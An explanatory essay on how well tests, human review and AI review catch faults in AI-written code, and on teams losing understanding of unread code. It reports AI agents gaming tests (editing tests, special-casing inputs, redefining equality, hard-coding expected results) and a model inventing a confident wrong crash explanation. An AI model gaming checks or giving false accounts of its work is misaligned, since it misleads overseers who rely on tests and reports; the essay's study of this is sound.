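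The kernel's developers have also argued about how much to record. In the Linux kernel documentation for version 7.0, they asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and the model version, but not the prompt. In July 2026 Christian Brauner proposed replacing these details with "LLM", arguing that they gave AI companies free advertising and were of little use. Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants*, circulated the proposal and mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing the lines. The Linux kernel documentation now uses the shorter form. If one version of a model turns out to make a particular mistake, the line will no longer help anyone find the other patches that version wrote.

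Taking full responsibility under the kernel's rule doesn't make a volunteer liable under the EU directive, which exempts free, open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is not exempt. If a faulty patch to Linux caused an infusion pump to give a patient too much of a drug, the pump's manufacturer could have to compensate the patient, even if the volunteer who signed the patch had read every line.

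## How well do today's checks catch faults in AI-written code?

A signature establishes who is responsible for code, but someone or something still has to find the faults. Most teams use tests, human reviewers, AI reviewers or a mix of these, and researchers have measured how well each works on AI-written code. Some of the results are for outdated models, and several come from companies that sell review tools.

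### Code that passes its tests

Developers often compare coding models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. For each one, a model reads a description and writes a patch, a change to the existing code. An automatic grader then runs the project's tests on the patched code.

METR (2026) studied whether maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, would accept AI-written patches that pass the tests. Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for three projects. They didn't know whether a patch came from a person or an AI. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

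METR adjusted that figure for the maintainers' strictness. It also showed them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and they approved only 68 percent. METR divided each model's approval rate by that 68 percent, so a rate of 34 percent counted as 50 percent. Some of the rejected AI patches were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere in the program or didn't solve the problem.

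The newest models in the comparison were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025. Each had one attempt and could not respond to comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The result is therefore better evidence about what tests miss than about what current models can do.

Stricter tests find some of these faults. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) report in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* that a tougher set of tests called SWE-ABS rejected about a fifth of the previously passing patches from the 30 top-ranked agents. But tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that people often write tests to confirm one particular fix, so the tests may reject other fixes that also work. For example, a test might require an error message to have exact wording that nobody had asked for.

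Tests of whether a program works often don't check what it should refuse to do. For example, an agent might write a page where customers download their invoices. The page may return the right invoice in every test, yet let anyone download another customer's invoice by changing a number in the web address.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested AI-written code on 200 feature requests that human programmers had once implemented insecurely. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 wrote working code for 61 percent of the requests, but only 10.5 percent of its solutions were also secure. The requests were unusually easy to get wrong, since people had already done so, and the model dates from May 2025. Osmani cites a broader comparison by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Across 470 open-source changes, those written with AI had 1.5 to 2 times as many security problems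 as those written by people alone.

An agent can also pass tests by cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the instructions, so an agent could pass only by violating the instructions. In one version based on SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a test's input and returned the expected answer, or redefined how two values were compared for equality. Hiding the tests almost eliminated the cheating, but it also made honest work harder, because the agents could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes.

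### A compiler built against its tests

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described an experiment in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler. The agents worked in parallel for two weeks without internet access. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000 and produced about 100,000 lines of Rust. The compiler could build a working version of Linux for three processor families, as well as the database SQLite and the game Doom. It passed 99 percent of most compiler test suites, including the "torture tests" that GCC's developers run on their own compiler.

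Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and tools around the agents. He wrote that the tests had to be nearly perfect, because Claude would otherwise solve the wrong problem. When the agents began compiling Linux, they all ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then had GCC compile a random selection of Linux's files and used the new compiler for the rest. If the system failed, the fault had to be in a file the new compiler had compiled, so different agents could work on different bugs.

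This method depended on having a mature compiler to compare with, which most software projects lack. The agents' compiler also relied on GCC to compile some of the code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs. Its machine code ran slower than the code GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. Late in the project, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked.

Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, reviewed the code and was impressed by much of it, but he thought several choices suggested that the agents had aimed to pass tests rather than build something general. One example involved the standard header files that C programs begin by loading, which describe the functions the system provides. Real header files are hard for a compiler to read, and Lattner found that the agents had written some of the contents needed for the tests into the compiler itself. One of the first bug reports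 from the public was that the compiler failed on the "Hello, world" program in its own instructions, because it could not find the header files on that user's machine.

The criticism is fair, but it doesn't make the achievement trivial. Linux has millions of lines of code, and nobody could get it to start by memorising a few expected answers. The tests were good evidence that the compiler could handle similar programs on machines set up like Carlini's, but weaker evidence that it could handle other programs and machines. Random programs from a tool like Csmith would be a better check, because the agents could not have prepared for them.

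Carlini, whose job used to be breaking into computer systems to find their weaknesses, wrote that he was uneasy about programmers deploying software they had never verified themselves.

### What human reviewers do

Surveys conflict somewhat on how much AI-written code people still read. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, with sponsorship from CodeRabbit. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 82 percent said developers at their organisations still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. But 58 percent said they understood a change's intent but not every detail, and another 11 percent mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Forty-five percent said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

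In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who answered the question, 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. About half said they carefully review most or all of it anyway, and about half had trouble spotting problems in code that looks plausible. The researchers recruited people through LinkedIn and a paid survey site and did not aim for a representative sample, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

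Scientists who write their own programs check them even less formally. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) collected accounts of how they evaluate code from AI. Of these accounts, 53 percent mentioned running the code, but only 3 percent mentioned automated tests and 2 percent a review by someone else.

People may also overestimate how carefully they read. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. Some passages were labelled as written by an AI tool, though people had written all the code. Each passage had the label for some participants but not for others, so any difference came from the label.

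Participants looked at labelled code for longer, spending an extra 15 seconds, or about 60 percent more time, on one complicated 25-line passage. But their eyes did not make shorter jumps from point to point, which would have been a sign of closer reading. Many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, though the recordings showed only that they had spent more time on it. The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not score who found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

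For *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked 239 practitioners to compare how they review changes by people and by AI. Sixty-five percent said they start out trusting the AI's changes less. The table shows how their other answers differed.

| What reviewers said | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| They approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41% | 24% |
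| They approve mainly because they can reason through every critical case | 29% | 55% |
| They block a change if one part remains uncertain | 19% | 44% |

These habits would be sensible, given what tests miss. But the survey recorded only what people say they do, and most reviewers say they lack the time to reason through every critical case.

In an experiment summarised by Rahman and colleagues, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed code revisions, some of them wrong. Labelling the code as human or AI work made no clear difference, but developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. If coding agents produce larger and more complicated changes, human review will get worse when people need it most.

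Reading AI-written code carefully still seems to help. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh, and all but one said they had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who said they read carefully reported accepting fewer such bugs. This is only a correlation between self-reports, and careful readers may differ in other ways, such as having more time.

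Public records of code changes are less subjective but can be interpreted in more than one way. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined AI agents' changes to GitHub projects in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. In mid-2025, more than half of the accepted changes had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to 14 percent, the usual share for human changes. However, the only reviewer was often the person who had set the agent to work. Whether agents' changes get more or less independent review than human ones depends on whether that person counts as a reviewer or as the author.

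The trend may be the reverse inside companies. Osmani cites figures from Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers. As teams went from low to high use of AI, the number of changes merged without review rose by 31 percent, and incidents per change more than tripled. Faros sells tools for measuring such things, and teams that adopt AI quickly may also change in other ways. The matter would be easier to settle if more organisations counted the faults that reach their users, but only 22 percent of respondents in the LeadDev survey said theirs did.

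### What AI reviewers catch

Anthropic has an AI reviewer read nearly every change to its own code. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a product announcement from March 2026, several agents look for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings to remove false alarms and rank the rest by severity. A person still decides whether to approve the change. The share of changes that received substantial review comments rose from 16 percent before the company used this system to 54 percent afterwards. Engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the system's findings as incorrect. In one case it flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped users from logging in to a service, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have noticed the problem.

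These figures show that the reviewer leaves comments and that engineers seldom disagree with them, but not how many faults it misses. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and concluded that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them.

All those bugs had already got past Anthropic's engineers and its other checks, so catching a third of them is a real improvement, but the other two-thirds would still have reached users. Osmani guesses that code that fails in use often looks fine when someone reads the change on its own. For example, a line may fail only when a million people use the service at once, or when another program sends it unexpected input. A human or AI reviewer who sees only the change would struggle to foresee such failures.

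Shen and colleagues directly measured how often AI reviewers approve wrong patches. Three Claude models reviewed the same 90 patches to Django, a framework for building websites, at three settings that control how much work a model does before answering. The reviewers could read the whole project, run it and write their own tests. All 90 had passed the ordinary tests. By the stricter tests and some further checking, 55 were wrong and 35 correct. The table gives the share of the wrong patches that each reviewer approved.

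| Reviewer | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

False alarms were much rarer. Opus rejected two of the 35 correct patches at every setting. At low effort, it gave its verdict without reasoning first in 18 reviews. It approved the patch in all 18, and six of those approvals were wrong.

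Suppose a team has 1,000 patches that pass its tests, and 167 of them are wrong, about the proportion for Django. At high effort, Opus would approve about 76 of the wrong patches and 785 of the correct ones. The share of correct patches would rise from 83 percent before review to 91 percent among those approved. That is well worth 12 cents a patch, but if the team relied on this review alone, about one in every 11 patches it shipped would still be wrong.

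The true error rate could be lower, because some of the approvals may have been right. Another Claude model judged that only six of the 55 wrong patches had original problem descriptions that clearly required the behaviour the stricter tests checked for, and that 32 had descriptions that did not. There is also some doubt about how well the results apply to private code, because Django is public and Opus had evidently seen many of the official fixes in training. Given only the problem descriptions, it reproduced about two-thirds of the new lines in those fixes. Where memory seemed to decide a review, it approved 71 percent of the wrong patches, compared with 46 percent in its other reviews, though harder patches might explain that difference.

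The experiment also did not test the most thorough kind of AI review, such as Anthropic's system, which costs $15 to $25 for an average change, well over 100 times as much as Opus at high effort. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software includes an AI review step, though their results are hardly favorable to AI review.

### When a model reviews its own work

In the LeadDev survey, 47 percent of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Goldman's argument about second opinions implies that this helps only if the reviewer is less likely to approve faulty code than correct code.

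Different models often make the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. With four options and equally likely wrong answers, they would agree by chance a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had the most strongly correlated errors, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

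Multiple-choice questions differ from code review, but Ron and colleagues found a similar pattern when agents from different companies made the same geometry mistake. A model reviewing its own work would probably do even worse. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that if neither the writer nor the reviewer has a separate specification, the reviewer can only check the code against itself. If an agent misreads "largest value", as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Richter and Papadakis's tests, a second copy of the same model will probably accept that reading.

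Models that judge other models' work also tend to favour their own. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes earlier research in which this preference was mostly justified, because the stronger models were better at both writing and judging. But the preference was harmful on tasks where the model had made a mistake, which are the ones that matter in a review.

Self-review can still be useful. *When Does a Second Model Help?* found that when the same model reviewed the same work twice, only about half of all the problems it raised appeared in both reviews. A second review can therefore catch something the first missed, but it can't be relied on to correct a shared misunderstanding.

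How much an AI review adds depends on what the writer has already checked. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review their own and each other's programs. GPT-5.5 improved its work by reviewing it, while Claude gained little, perhaps because it had already caught most of the faults a reviewer could find. Reviewers also introduced faults. In one case, a reviewer replaced a correct rule in a program with one that failed hidden tests.

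When the same model writes and reviews code, the review is more like an author rechecking their own work. A team can get closer to a second opinion by giving the reviewer information the writer did not produce, such as a specification or tests written by a person. A different model may help, though models from different companies can still share a mistake. People can help too. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites 2024 research in which models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than people working alone but sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with such a model reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did by itself.

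### A team that forbids reading

Some teams have stopped reading code altogether. StrongDM sells software that controls who can use a company's servers and databases. In July 2025 it set up a three-person team with the rule that people must neither write nor review code. The team described its methods in February 2026.

At first its agents cheated on narrow tests, for example by writing a function that returned "true" whatever the input. The team responded by writing "scenarios", which describe what a user should be able to do from beginning to end. It often keeps these outside the code, where the agents writing the software can't see them. Researchers do something similar when they set aside data to test a model after training it.

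Scenarios rarely produce as clear a pass or fail as ordinary tests, particularly when the program itself uses a language model, so the team has a model judge what fraction of the attempts would probably satisfy the user. The team also had agents build imitations of services its software connects to, including Slack, Jira and Google Docs. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour on these imitations, including dangerous failures that it could not safely cause in the real services. The method is expensive. The team suggested that a company spending less than $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer still had room for improvement.

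Hidden scenarios work well against the form of cheating in *ImpossibleBench*, because an agent can't write code to fit a test it has never seen. But each report that a program failed a scenario gives the agent a little information about what that scenario contains. After enough rounds, the program may fit the hidden scenarios as closely as Carlini's compiler fitted its tests, so the team would need to keep writing new scenarios. A model that judges the results may also share the misunderstandings of the agent that wrote the code, and an imitation of Slack may leave out the odd behaviour that causes trouble in the real one.

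StrongDM's team showed that people can build working products without reading the code, and the company published some of the software its agents had built. But its description gave no rate of faults, outages or security problems to compare with those of a team that reads its code. Those rates are the most important evidence. StrongDM guards access to other companies' databases, so how often its method lets through a security hole matters more than whether it can produce a working product.

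CodeRabbit is more cautious. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of its low-risk changes ship without human review. The company records the defects that each engineer introduces, which most organisations don't do, though the record includes only defects that someone has noticed. Engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review have to submit their work to a human reviewer until their record improves.

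### Which faults get past which checks

No check in these studies covers every kind of fault, and some faults get past several checks for the same reason. The table lists the checks that tend to miss each kind of fault and those more likely to find it.

| Fault | Checks that tend to miss it | Checks more likely to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results on unusual inputs | Ordinary tests, quick AI reviews | Stricter or random tests |
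| Working code with a security hole | Tests of the program's features | Tests that imitate an attacker, review aimed at security |
| Code written to satisfy particular tests | Those tests | Hidden tests, reading |
| A misread request | Tests and reviews by the model that misread it | A specification, or a person using the product |
| A plausible mistake in a large, complex change | Hurried human readers | Smaller changes, tests of each part |
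| Code that works but is hard to change | Tests | Maintainers who know the project |
| Failure only under real conditions | Reading the change by itself | Gradual release, monitoring |

While an agent works, it may delete files, read passwords or send data to another service. These actions may leave no trace in the finished program, so checks on the code can miss them. For example, an agent could wipe a database while writing a correct function for adding two numbers. Most coding tools can ask the user to approve such actions first, but this check depends on how carefully people answer.

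Wu and colleagues found that 64 percent of the developers they studied often approved at least one type of agent action without looking at it closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent did this. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to do this, even after accounting for how much they used agents. Only 20 percent of the developers kept or examined a log of what their agents had done.

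Restricting what an agent can access helps here even when the user approves everything, and 53 percent of the developers said they did this. Reviewing the finished code more strictly would not help.

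## What is lost when nobody understands the code?

Even if a team's checks caught every fault in the code its agents wrote, nobody on the team might be able to say why the programs worked or how best to change them. Programmers used to gain that understanding as a by-product of writing and reviewing code. Researchers have begun to measure how much of it people lose when a model writes the code, but the best-known argument for why it matters is about forty years old.

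### The theory of a program

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that programmers' main product is their own knowledge, and the program text is secondary. In *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985), he calls this knowledge a theory, a word he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone with a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a payment routine could say which of the bank's rules each part handles, why the routine waits before retrying a failed payment, and where a new kind of refund should go.

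Naur's main example is a compiler that worked very well. A second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The original group gave them the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice. In several major cases, the second group still proposed patches that didn't use facilities the compiler already had, which the documentation discussed at length. The patches would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Members of the original group saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

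Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original group's guidance. After about ten years, a member of that group learned that the original structure was still visible, but additions of many kinds had made it useless.

Tests might not have prevented this. Naur points out that there are usually many correct ways to make a change, and that only someone with the theory can tell which ones fit the design.

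He found that repairing a 200,000-line system that monitored factories depended on people in the same way. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for years. They relied almost entirely on the annotated code and what they already knew, and could not think of any other documentation that would help. Customers' programmers had the documentation and training, but regularly ran into problems that the first group cleared up easily.

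Naur considers a program dead once the team that has its theory breaks up, even if computers go on running it. He says reviving one from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible". On this account, a program that an agent wrote and nobody read was never alive, because no team ever had its theory.

Naur's evidence is two cases that he knew at first hand or heard about from people involved, and "impossible" seems too strong. When Sheldon Best left the FORTRAN project, two colleagues worked out enough of his design from what he had written to finish the compiler, though they had the advantage of having been on the same team.

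Naur also thought that only people could have a program's theory, because it depends on seeing similarities that nobody can reduce to rules, such as those between faces or tunes. Models now recognise faces and tunes without hand-written rules, so this argument doesn't rule out a model having a program's theory. But the model may not keep the theory for long. An engineer quoted in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) observes that an agent loses whatever it worked out during a session when the session ends. The agent can leave notes for the next session, but these may not be enough, since the second group in Naur's example had excellent notes and still lacked the theory.

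### What reviewers talk about

Code review is one way a program's theory can spread through a team. Bacchelli and Bird, the Microsoft researchers whose count of review comments Osmani cites, also asked programmers why they reviewed code. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* reports that 44 percent of the 873 who answered named finding defects as their main reason. But defects were only the fourth most common subject of the 570 comments the researchers counted. Most of the 78 comments about defects pointed out small errors of logic, and five concerned security.

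The largest group of comments, 29 percent, suggested improvements unrelated to correctness, such as following better practices, removing unused code or making the code easier to read. Next came questions and answers about what a change did and why. Osmani lists teaching first among the purposes of the other comments, but the researchers found only 12 that were specifically about passing on knowledge. They had not expected any, because people can learn from a change without commenting on it.

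One review comment that prevents a security hole may be worth more than fifty about variable names, so counting comments doesn't prove that finding bugs was a minor benefit of review.

Programmers said that finding bugs required more understanding of the change than any other purpose of code review. Eighty-two percent said that reviewers who already knew the files gave different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper and more detailed. A team that stops learning how its code works will therefore also get worse at finding faults when it does read the code.

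Meta already approves some code changes without a human reviewer. Houck reports that its automated system, RADAR, has let through more than 331,000 changes. These caused incidents one-fiftieth as often as other changes, and engineers reversed them about a third as often. But RADAR handles only changes of low or medium risk, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well it reviews. Its developers warn that people may pass on less knowledge as automation expands.

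### Learning with an assistant

People also have to learn to understand code in the first place. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study done for a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, tested whether AI help interferes with this learning. The 52 participants regularly programmed in Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. The others had the instructions and web search. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI.

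The group with the assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic's summary. The gap was widest on questions about debugging. People with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers think the people without AI learned from their mistakes. The median person in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the group with AI.

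Scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| What they did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
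| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The study is weak evidence that four and a half minutes of questions can more than double what someone learns, because only two people scored 86 percent and participants chose how to use the assistant. The more curious or capable ones may have asked the better questions. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores.

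The experiment covered an hour's work with one library and a model that is now old. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to do more harm to learning, because agents require less effort from users. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) is more cautious. Controlled experiments repeatedly find that people who had AI help do no better, or do worse, once that help is gone. But these experiments are small, and companies' data on AI use at work don't measure learning, so nobody yet knows whether skills are declining across the profession.

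### Understanding code one has just produced

Knowing a library is different from knowing one's own program. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a game like noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Some used an agent that edited their files. The rest used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

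Students who used the agent worked faster and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what a particular part was for. Everyone then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it did not do much better, although they started from better code. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of that code, the agent's users did worse than the others, yet they still preferred the agent.

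In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) planted faults in short programs and asked 35 students, academics and developers to find them. Each participant searched one program they had written, one they had produced with a chat model, and one they had never seen.

| Program | Faults found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
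| Produced with a model | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

The model had saved people about ten minutes of programming, but they took 30 seconds longer in the search. By those averages, someone would have to come back to the code 20 times to lose the time they had saved, and they would also miss more faults each time. One participant stopped checking once the tests passed and called the rest "a problem for my future self".

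These programs were tiny, and the participants had finished them recently. They said they had spotted 59 percent of the faults they found in their own code by remembering what they had written, an advantage that would presumably fade over months. Unread code from an agent is probably closest to the program the participants had never seen, where they missed a third of the faults.

Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, uses "cognitive debt" to mean the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding of its software. Storey points out that even before AI, one person seldom understood all of a large system. A team needs only enough understanding among its members to change the system safely.

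In the survey of Bangladeshi developers by Latif and colleagues, 93 percent agreed that AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterwards. How well they understood code depended less on their seniority than on whether they had written it or whether it followed conventions their team shared. If this is right, a team could preserve some understanding with little effort by making its agents follow strict conventions.

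Well-documented cases of a team that could not repair code it had never read are hard to find, perhaps because companies keep such failures quiet or because AI agents repair most of what they break. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 articles, mostly by practitioners, about people losing track of their own software. According to one article, a ten-minute fix becomes "a four-hour forensic investigation" when nobody understands the system, though the times are an illustration and were not measured.

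### Why losing machine code cost so little

Most programmers can no longer read machine code, and few miss being able to. They still have the source code to work from, and when a compiler goes wrong, they can turn to the people who wrote it. Those people have what Naur would call a theory of the compiler, and they can fix it once for every user.

Perhaps reading source code will become a specialist skill in the same way. A company whose unread payment routine failed could then call in an expert. But the expert would be new to the design, like Naur's second group, and unlike them would have no original group to ask. The skill will also be harder to learn if beginners hand AI the tasks that used to teach it.

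### Asking the model to explain

A model can explain code whenever someone asks, which few former colleagues will do, but it is unclear how much people learn from the explanations. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, participants who asked for explanations did well on the quiz. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64 percent on questions about it, while nine who worded their requests in technical terms averaged 74 percent. Both groups are too small to settle whether asking for explanations helps people learn.

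An explanation of faulty code is less reliable when it comes from the system that made the mistake. Many of the coding agents that repeated Knight and Leveson's missile experiment wrongly assumed that the smallest circle containing three points must pass through all of them. An agent asked to explain such a program might describe its method accurately. A reader who knew some geometry could spot the mistake more easily in that description than in the code, but other readers would probably accept it.

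Explanations of why something happened are riskier than descriptions of what the code does. One of the articles that Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed warns that a model may "invent a confident-sounding reason". Claude did much the same when it blamed Vendetect's crash on a function that calls itself, and the program's author believed it. The author could have tested that explanation without understanding the function. If it were right, the function would have called itself a great many times before the crash, and a log would have recorded those calls. A team that depends on a model's explanations should ask the model what else would be true if an explanation were correct, then check.

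### Writing it again

Naur would have agreed with those who say that cheap code can be replaced instead of understood. He advised teams to discard a dead program and solve the problem again from scratch, which he thought would cost no more than reviving it and possibly less. Agents have made writing a new program far cheaper.

However, Naur wanted people to do the rewriting because they would build a new theory as they worked. If an agent does it, the team will understand the new program no better than the old one. The new program may also lose behavior that nobody wrote down. Suppose the old payment routine waits two seconds before contacting one bank, because that bank rejects faster requests. If no test or document mentions the delay, an agent working from the specification will leave it out.

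Rewriting is therefore safest when people can state and check everything that matters, as with a program that compresses files and must return them unchanged. It is also safer when the team can run the old and new versions side by side for a while and compare results. Neither condition helps much if the old program is failing now.

### When there are only minutes

If the payment routine starts charging customers twice because of a change made that morning, the team can go back to the previous version without understanding the code. Some practitioners in Tavantzis and colleagues' review recommend small, separate changes partly because they are easier to reverse.

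Restoring an earlier version of the program won't help if the cause is outside it. Suppose the bank starts sending its confirmations late, and the payment routine treats a late confirmation as a failed payment and tries again, charging the customer twice. Every earlier version would do the same. Someone who knew the routine might suspect the retries at once. If nobody has read it, the team could ask an AI agent, which can search the code and logs much faster than a person can. But if the agent blames the wrong part, nobody has the experience to notice, and there is little time to test its answer. A hasty fix might stop the double charges by cancelling genuine orders.

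The team could instead switch off payments while it investigates. The shop would lose some sales, but an hour's delay would do no lasting harm. A hospital can't switch off a ventilator while an agent looks for the fault, so its engineers need either a simple backup they understand or someone on duty who already knows how the main system works.

Teams can find out in advance which position they are in by breaking a copy of the system on purpose and timing how long the person on call takes to restore it, once with the coding agent and once without.
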